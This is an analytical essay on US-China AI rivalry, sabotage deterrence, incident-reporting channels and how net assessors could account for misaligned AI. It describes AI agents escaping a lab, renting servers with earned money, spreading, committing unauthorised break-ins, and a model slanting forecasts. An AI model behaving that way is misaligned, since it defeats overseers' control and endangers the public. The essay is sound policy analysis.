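Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments can't tell what their rivals have and assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the period before AGI, provided each side could see roughly how far the other had got, for example from published test results and the size of its computing clusters. Once AGI existed, both sides could use it to forecast how a rival would react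 to sanctions or a blockade.

This argument depends partly on how soon AGI will arrive. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so hurrying could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period is already short, and racing through it would save little time and leave even less time for safety work.

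Kreps's argument also depends on forecasts that both sides can trust. She discusses accidental errors, such as hallucinations, and wants shared procedures for handling them. She sees an advantage in AI systems tending to give similar answers, because rivals would then expect the same consequences from the same move. But leading models also share many of their forecasting errors, so Blue and Red could agree on a wrong prediction. A misaligned model that slanted its forecasts would be worse, because leaders would be relying on it in a crisis.

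### Restraint and joint precautions

Brundage thinks rivals have a reason to cooperate because neither the United States nor China would benefit if the other lost control of its AI entirely. He compares this to nuclear security. American planners can imagine a few cases where they would want to break into China's nuclear command system, but on the whole they are better off if China guards its weapons well. He expects the two countries to find common ground on human oversight of AI, on protecting the most capable models from theft, and on preventing AI from helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

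Whether restraint makes sense depends on how likely and how damaging a disaster would be, as in the race game. But even when both sides would benefit from a precaution, each may leave it to the other, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose taking a precaution sets a side back 3 units but makes each side safer by 2. A side that acts alone loses 1 unit overall, but if both act, each gains 1. Governments need agreements mainly for measures like this one, which burden a country more than they benefit it but less than they benefit both countries together.

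Brundage therefore wants inspections and incentives as well as common standards, noting that the Soviet Union blatantly violated the treaty banning biological weapons. He thinks effective governance would cost a trivial amount compared with what companies are spending on AI, though it could be much harder politically. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an article by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to overtake its rival has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

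### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way for rivals to restrain each other without trust, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, the others would sabotage its project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the great powers were already in roughly this position. A rival would have reason to sabotage the project whether it expected the project to succeed or to escape control, because either outcome would endanger it.

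The strategy needs no treaty, and Red does not have to believe Blue's promises. But it protects against a rogue AI only if sabotage makes loss of control less likely.

Suppose Red's project has a chance p of losing control if nobody interferes. Blue's sabotage stops the project with probability s. If the sabotage fails, Red carries on, but its chance of losing control rises by h, because it hurries or because the attack damaged its monitoring systems. Sabotage lowers the overall risk only if

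(1 − s) × (p + h) < p,

which rearranges to

h < p × s / (1 − s).

If p is 10 percent, an attack that succeeds half the time lowers the risk only if h is below 10 percentage points, and one that succeeds a fifth of the time lowers it only if h is below 2.5 points. This calculation overstates the case for sabotage because it leaves out the harm of any war that follows and assumes that Red never rebuilds.

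The threat of attack alone could also raise the risk. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes how a state might protect its AI projects from attack by hardening them, hiding them or making them quicker to recover. Some of these measures could make an accident harder to contain. Outsiders can't scrutinise a laboratory they don't know about. Backup copies of a model would help Red resume work after an air strike, but would also give its engineers more copies to find and shut down if the model turned out to be misaligned.

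Mueller also points out that many attacks could remain covert, which makes them hard to deter with threats of retaliation. Covert sabotage could also confuse Red's safety engineers. If they found their monitoring systems switched off, they might not know whether to suspect a foreign agency or their own model.

Brundage's account of preemptive war contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, which became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and contact between the rivals' armed forces. He thinks the balance in AI could change within weeks or months, which might push a government to strike on incomplete information.

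Jacquelyn Schneider's work suggests this danger may be smaller than it looks. In Brands's book, she concludes from experiments and war games that fear is "far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence". If she is right, a frightened government may hold back from attacking. But a state making a bid for dominance could then doubt that its rivals would carry out their threats, which would weaken the deterrent.

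Even successful sabotage of a rival's project only gains time. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Anyone who stops a rival's project but continues their own still faces that problem.

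### What each kind of cooperation would reveal

Rivals can cooperate without agreeing to slow down. Forms of cooperation differ in what they could achieve and how much each side would have to disclose.

| Form of cooperation | What it could help prevent | What the rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an escaped system | Mistaking an accident for an attack | What the system can do and which flaws it exploited |
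| Help with attribution | Retaliating against the wrong country | Which networks the helper can watch |
| Shared safety research | Failures that better testing would catch | How to test models, and perhaps how to improve them |
| Agreed limits | Cutting corners to win a race | Where the chips are, who uses them and for what |

A warning is useful only if the government receiving it has some reason to believe it. Suppose a cyberattack hits Shanghai, and Beijing is 80 percent sure that Washington ordered it. Washington then says that an American AI has escaped. Beijing thinks Washington would say this 90 percent of the time if it were true, and 30 percent of the time if Washington had ordered the attack and wanted an excuse.

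Before the warning, the odds that Washington ordered the attack were 4 to 1. The warning multiplies them by 30/90, which lowers the probability to about 57 percent. If Beijing would confront Washington only when more than 75 percent sure, the warning prevents a confrontation. If Washington would be equally likely to send the warning whether or not it had ordered the attack, Beijing's estimate stays at 80 percent and the warning has no effect.

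A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the damage or comes with detailed records that are hard to fake. But those records might also show Beijing how the system works, so they may be what officials least want to hand over.

Governments also can't warn each other about incidents they haven't heard of. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. In 2026, developers sometimes took weeks to notice what their agents were doing, so warnings could have come late even with a perfect hotline.

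Experts disagree about the threshold for a notification. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to a website or other online resource in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would produce more warnings, including some about trivial events, and would reveal more about each country's agents. With a high threshold, a warning might come only after the agents had spread.

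Help with attribution could be even more sensitive. To prove that an attack came from an escaped AI, American investigators might have to share traffic records from networks that Chinese officials didn't know the Americans could read. Laboratory logs reveal less about spying, and they held much of the evidence in the Hugging Face case, so the two governments could start by requiring laboratories to preserve them.

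Brundage suggests several kinds of shared safety work, including joint research, talks between companies' safety teams and visits to laboratories. Published research reveals little new, but private test results can reveal what a model is able to do, and a method for making a model follow instructions may also make it more useful to an army. If Blue helped Red protect its models from criminals, Blue's own spies would also find those models harder to steal. Brundage thinks both sides might still gain from working together on security, because stopping the best hackers may require designs that scientists around the world can openly test.

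Agreed limits would require rivals to reveal the most. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so hard to separate that inspectors would need access to each country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. This might reduce fears of a surprise attack, but it would do little about loss of control in civilian systems. The agents in the 2026 incidents came from commercial laboratories.

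Inspectors could count chips instead, but a chip isn't always located in the country that uses it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If that had happened, inspectors who saw only legally acquired chips inside China would have missed nearly 40 percent of the total. New American rules in November 2026 tightened access through both routes.

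### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China said it was willing to work with others on global rules and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a report in Bulgaria's 24 Chasa relaying Radio China. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

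Little more happened until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". This goal concerns misuse by people, and two governments can pursue it without believing that an AI might act on its own. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected a broad agenda that might even include AI's effects on youth employment. He thought leaving disputes over chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

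On 20 September, about two months after the Hugging Face attack, Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Bessent said future talks could cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

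The official accounts of the agreement were similar apart from the name. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, with the next exchange "by November 2026". *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with an exchange "in November 2026". Xinhua also reported that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. They could use such an arrangement for an AI incident, although Xinhua did not mention one.

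The two governments disagree more about wider rules. Xi said the countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed China agreed. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, wanted the United Nations to play a central part in governing AI. In November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

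Xi's statement makes human control part of China's official position, but gives little idea of what he thinks might threaten that control. He could mean preventing an AI from escaping, stopping officers from deferring to machines, or keeping companies under the state's supervision. An American analyst couldn't tell from his wording how likely Chinese leaders think a disaster is.

Chinese news outlets have also discussed what cooperation should involve. In its editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily supported talks to manage risks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting high-technology exports. Gilad Abiri was more specific in his Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposing that the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties would fill a gap, because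 an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would include methods for testing advanced models and that the two sides would have a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries.

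Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people must be involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that neither government put this agreement into a written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, and that American officials haven't explained whether a commander must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

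As of 17 November, the governments also had not publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next exchange. On 24 November, Caixin still described the exchange as due that month.

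McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. Because the talks leave out chip export controls, they are unlikely to produce limits on computing power. Warnings and an exchange of testing practices are more realistic, and Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in a crisis if it protects sensitive information. The best evidence that the channel works would be one government using it to report an incident the other had not yet noticed.

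## What would an assessment that included misaligned AI contain?

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing carries a warning only if someone decides to send one. A laboratory that loses control of its AI agents may prefer not to report it, and analysts in the other country would then have to rely on indirect signs.

### A nine-month lead

Red would need about nine months to match Blue's current best AI model. Two months ago, Red's leading laboratory lost track of some AI agents during a test of hacking skill. Its engineers shut down the ones they could find, told nobody outside the company, and postponed their next model. Security firms in three other countries have found AI agents running on rented servers. The agents pay the rent by doing small programming jobs, and nobody knows who launched them.

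Blue's analysts know about the lead, the postponed model and the agents on rented servers. They don't know about the accident.

A plain comparison would begin with what each side has. Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China put heavy weight on computing power and cited an estimate that Huawei would reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total capacity by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* compares the United States and China on seven dimensions (policy, hardware, models and software, energy, finance, social and economic effects, and military security), but loss of control is not among them.

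In the invented case, analysts making such a comparison would report that Blue leads and that its lead is growing, because Red has postponed a model. They would treat the postponement as good news for Blue, although a concealed accident caused it. Blue's leaders might then decide to press their advantage, perhaps by tightening chip controls while Red is struggling. The agents on rented servers would appear, if anywhere, in another department's report on cybercrime.

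A careful two-sided analyst would at least question how much a nine-month lead is worth. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that many leaders of AI laboratories expect performance to keep rising predictably with scale, which could bring superintelligence in three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical. The lead might be decisive if those leaders are right and matter little if they are wrong. A lead in the best model is also a poor measure of how widely each side uses AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol where participants warned against picturing a symmetric race, because China puts more weight on spreading AI through its existing industries.

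### What each model would add

Analysts using the reliability model would ask why Red postponed its model. If they suspected a fault, they would lower their estimate of what Red's AI-run forces could do. They would also have to check Blue's models for the same fault. Developers sometimes train a model on the output of a rival's better one, and if Red's laboratory did this with Blue's, the two models may share faults. Blue's laboratories could then have had a similar accident without noticing. Blue would have to decide whether to retest its own systems in the settings where they work before connecting more of them to command networks.

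Analysts using the shared-hazard model would estimate the chance that something has gone wrong in Red's laboratory that could also reach Blue. Suppose they initially put the chance of a serious containment failure there at 10 percent. They think a laboratory would postpone a model 60 percent of the time after such a failure and 15 percent of the time otherwise. The postponement then raises their estimate to about 31 percent. If they also think unexplained agents are two and a half times as likely to turn up abroad after such a failure as without one, the discovery on the rented servers raises the estimate to about 53 percent.

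Either sign alone would have left the chance below a third. The inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats the two signs as independent. But it gives the analysts who follow Red's product releases a practical reason to talk to those who read reports from hosting companies.

An estimate of 53 percent would change the case for pressing the advantage. More pressure would give Red's laboratory more reason to hide the accident and resume testing early. Blue might do better to tell Red privately what it knows about the agents and offer help without public blame, though this would look like giving away intelligence in a comparison of only the two sides.

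The agents on the rented servers also need an entry as a third actor, because they earn money and spend it on machines. Suppose the security firms count 600 copies one month and 750 the next. If the number keeps growing by 25 percent a month, there will be about 4,500 copies nine months after the first count. Blue's leaders have to decide whether to ask the host countries to cut the agents off, and whether the countries should all act at once. If one country acts first, the agents may move to the others, so analysts would want to know how the agents responded when hosting companies closed their accounts in the past.

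The growth figures are the same whether the agents escaped from Red, escaped from Blue or work for a criminal, so Blue can approach the host countries before anyone knows where the agents came from. But if a criminal is running the agents, they are not a third actor, and the police can deal with them by arresting him.

These decisions can conflict. Cutting off the servers quickly could destroy the evidence of who launched the agents, unless investigators copy it first. Sharing that evidence with Red could embarrass Blue if the agents turned out to run on a stolen Blue model. Red's laboratory is unlikely to confess if Blue is putting pressure on it. Reducing these decisions to a single score would hide the choices that leaders have to make.

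### When to use each model

The following rule is a proposal, not an established practice. Analysts should use the reliability model while a fault stays within the owning side's systems, and the shared-hazard model when a failure on either side could reach both. They should add an AI system as a third actor once it holds resources of its own.

One possible test for "of its own" is whether the system would still be running, with no person directing it, a month after its developer switched off every machine the developer controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would fail this test, since none remained by the end of July. The agents on the rented servers would pass if they really are working for themselves.

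Several models can apply at once. Blue's analysts need the reliability model for Blue's command networks, the shared-hazard model for Red's laboratory and the third-actor model for the rented servers. They may also have to change models quickly, because an agent with internet access could start as a fault in one laboratory and be renting servers abroad within hours.

One objection is that the rule requires analysts to know how far a fault has spread, which Red's laboratory is hiding. Analysts can partly answer this objection by using probabilities, such as the 53 percent estimate. They can also prepare the entries for a third actor before they need them.

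RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* supports that kind of preparation. It observes that American policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult events those forces might produce. But preparing for the worst is different from assuming it has happened.

### What to measure

Participants in the Federation's forum wanted signposts of what AI systems can do, such as automating research, working alone for long periods and contributing to military decisions. An assessor also needs to know how well people are controlling those systems, and five indicators would help.

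| Indicator | A usable form | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Incident counts | Unauthorised acts per 100,000 runs of the same test | Developers, outside testers and victims |
| Time to detection | Days from first act to discovery, grouped by when the incident began | Developers and owners of affected networks |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Research tasks that AI completes without a person correcting them | AI laboratories |
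| Dependence on common models | Chance that two military systems run on related models | Procurement offices and suppliers |
| Ability to shut systems down | Share of copies that operators can stop within an hour in a drill | Operators and cloud companies |

Incident counts mean little unless the assessment also reports the test conditions. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 test runs come to about 4 per 100,000. The British AI Security Institute's ten runs with unauthorised acts, out of 122, come to about 8,200 per 100,000. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the tests ran under different conditions and the institute counted other acts besides break-ins. To show a trend, an assessment would have to repeat the same test every few months.

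Time to detection can appear to get worse when monitoring improves. For example, Anthropic searched its old records and found a breach from April, which lengthened the average delay for the incidents found in July. Grouping incidents by when they began reduces the problem, although the latest months will always look too good because people have not yet found the incidents that take longest to detect.

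Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Writing code is only one part of research, and a company can define the share written by AI in a way that makes it look large or small. The share is still a useful indicator because it bears on how fast a lead could change. If AI doubled the pace of Blue's research but not Red's, a nine-month lead would grow to 21 months within a year. Blue's researchers would also have less time to check each result.

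An assessment could measure dependence on common models as the chance that two of Blue's military systems, picked at random, run on the same company's models. If 60 percent of the systems use one company's models, 30 percent a second's and 10 percent a third's, that chance is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46 percent. If the second and third companies trained their models in almost the same way, an analyst should count them together, which raises the figure to 52 percent.

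The ability to shut systems down is easy to overestimate. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Free Press, Anthropic wrote that it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all its customers. This shows that the government could make a cooperative company withdraw a model from sale. It doesn't show that the government could stop copies on machines the company doesn't control, or switch off a model that an air force needs in order to fly.

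### Evidence in private hands

Marshall's analysts studied governments, which left some evidence in budgets and on airfields, but private companies hold most of the evidence about AI failures. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) found that technical expertise was concentrated in a handful of firms. It predicted that voluntary sharing with the government would probably not be enough once the firms had more to lose from openness. The incidents of 2026 mostly support this prediction, since OpenAI took at least ten weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

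Governments have some access. Anthropic submits its models before release to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and to the British institute. These tests can show what a model is able to do, but not what thousands of agents did inside the company last month. California's SB 53 requires developers with high revenue to report incidents, protects whistleblowers, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. That is small for companies that spend billions on computing. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project has also warned that the law may not cover incidents like those of 2026.

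Red's failures are even harder to see, so a count of published incidents may make Blue look like the only side with a problem. An analyst could reduce this bias by giving less weight to laboratories' announcements and more to outside observations. In 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Hosting companies in third countries could similarly detect escaped agents if they keep good records. Participants in the Federation's forum warned that computing systems that are hard to audit make attribution more difficult.

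Measures of autonomy have a different problem, which is that the strongest models have reached the ceiling of the available tests. These tests usually rate a model by how long its tasks would take a skilled person. If the longest task takes a person two days, a model that completes nearly all the tasks might be capable of three days' work or three months'. A comparison could then show Blue and Red as level when Blue is far ahead. Testers can write longer tasks, but to time a month-long task they have to pay someone to work on it for a month. Until they have timed such tasks, an assessor should report the result as a minimum.

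### Preparing for an incident

CNAS recommends that the US government build awareness of what AI systems can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and readiness to contain an incident. It wants CAISI to become the government's centre of technical expertise and its lead agency on AI risk. It also wants officials to prepare contingency plans, practise them with companies, and plan how to require testing and information sharing if voluntary arrangements fail.

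A contingency plan for the invented case would settle important practical questions, such as who calls a hosting company in another country and what evidence the company will accept. CNAS also wants the government to discuss with other countries, including adversaries, how to respond to incidents. Blue would find it easier to approach Red about the missing agents if the two sides' engineers had already discussed how to respond to such an escape.

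The Federation of American Scientists proposes a new coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which would combine intelligence, operational planning and policy analysis. Another option is to make CAISI the lead agency. It already tests American models and could build up its expertise sooner, but analysts would have to combine its findings with intelligence about Red. In the invented case, the evidence is spread across a Blue laboratory, a Red laboratory and three other countries, so a hub looks more useful. But a hub would take time to set up, and existing agencies don't always share information with new ones.

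Of these proposals, CNAS's suggested mechanism for reviewing every incident afterwards would probably help net assessors most. If reviewers recorded the same facts each time, including when the incident began, who noticed it and how people stopped it, the assessors would eventually be able to compare incidents across years. They would need access to those records but should not run the response, for the same reason Marshall kept diagnosis separate from policy.

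### An office built to look decades ahead

In 1947 George Kennan, the State Department's first director of policy planning, told students at the National War College that a planner might get three or four months ahead of events on one question, but by the time he had written down his ideas, persuaded others and seen them act, the event would have happened "the day before yesterday". Gideon Rose retells this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of American Strategy* (2026). In the invented case, if a study of Blue's nine-month lead took a year, its findings would be out of date by more than the length of the lead.

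Jim Baker, who directed the Office of Net Assessment from 2015 to 2025, is now working on the wider problem. In Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*, he says the United States has "a tight time window to adapt" to AI. He thinks people pay too little attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and he sees the greatest risk in the "long-term viability of present institutions". The Office's 2016 study on AI had a narrower concern, predicting that robots and AI would make war cheaper and faster and reduce the advantage of expensive weapons such as $90 million jets.

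The Council on Foreign Relations' profile *Jim Baker* describes Baker's unfinished book, *The Fitness of Nations*, which assesses countries on more than a hundred criteria in nine dimensions, from population and territory to governance, innovation and military power. The aim is to show both where a country stands and where it is heading. An assessor could add a country's record of finding and stopping its own AI failures to these criteria, but an AI that belonged to no country would still need a separate entry.

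His new employer lets him see evidence that the Office would have struggled to get. The employer also has a commercial interest in how governments understand AI, which readers should consider when weighing his judgments about the technology.

Baker describes the problem as both urgent and decades long, and there are reasons to keep the long view. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, questions the belief that a two-year window will decide the contest. It points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's later paper moved the date to 2028. An office that reorganised around each such forecast would get little useful work done.

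Dividing the work by how fast things change would make more sense. An incident centre could update counts of escaped agents every day. Schäfer and colleagues describe a neighbouring discipline, strategic foresight, whose practitioners explore alternative futures with scenarios and repeated surveys of experts. Net assessors could borrow those methods for possible third actors that have no record yet, and keep their own for the habits of organisations. For example, the way Red's laboratories treat an engineer who reports an accident affects whether the next accident stays hidden, and it will probably change only over years.
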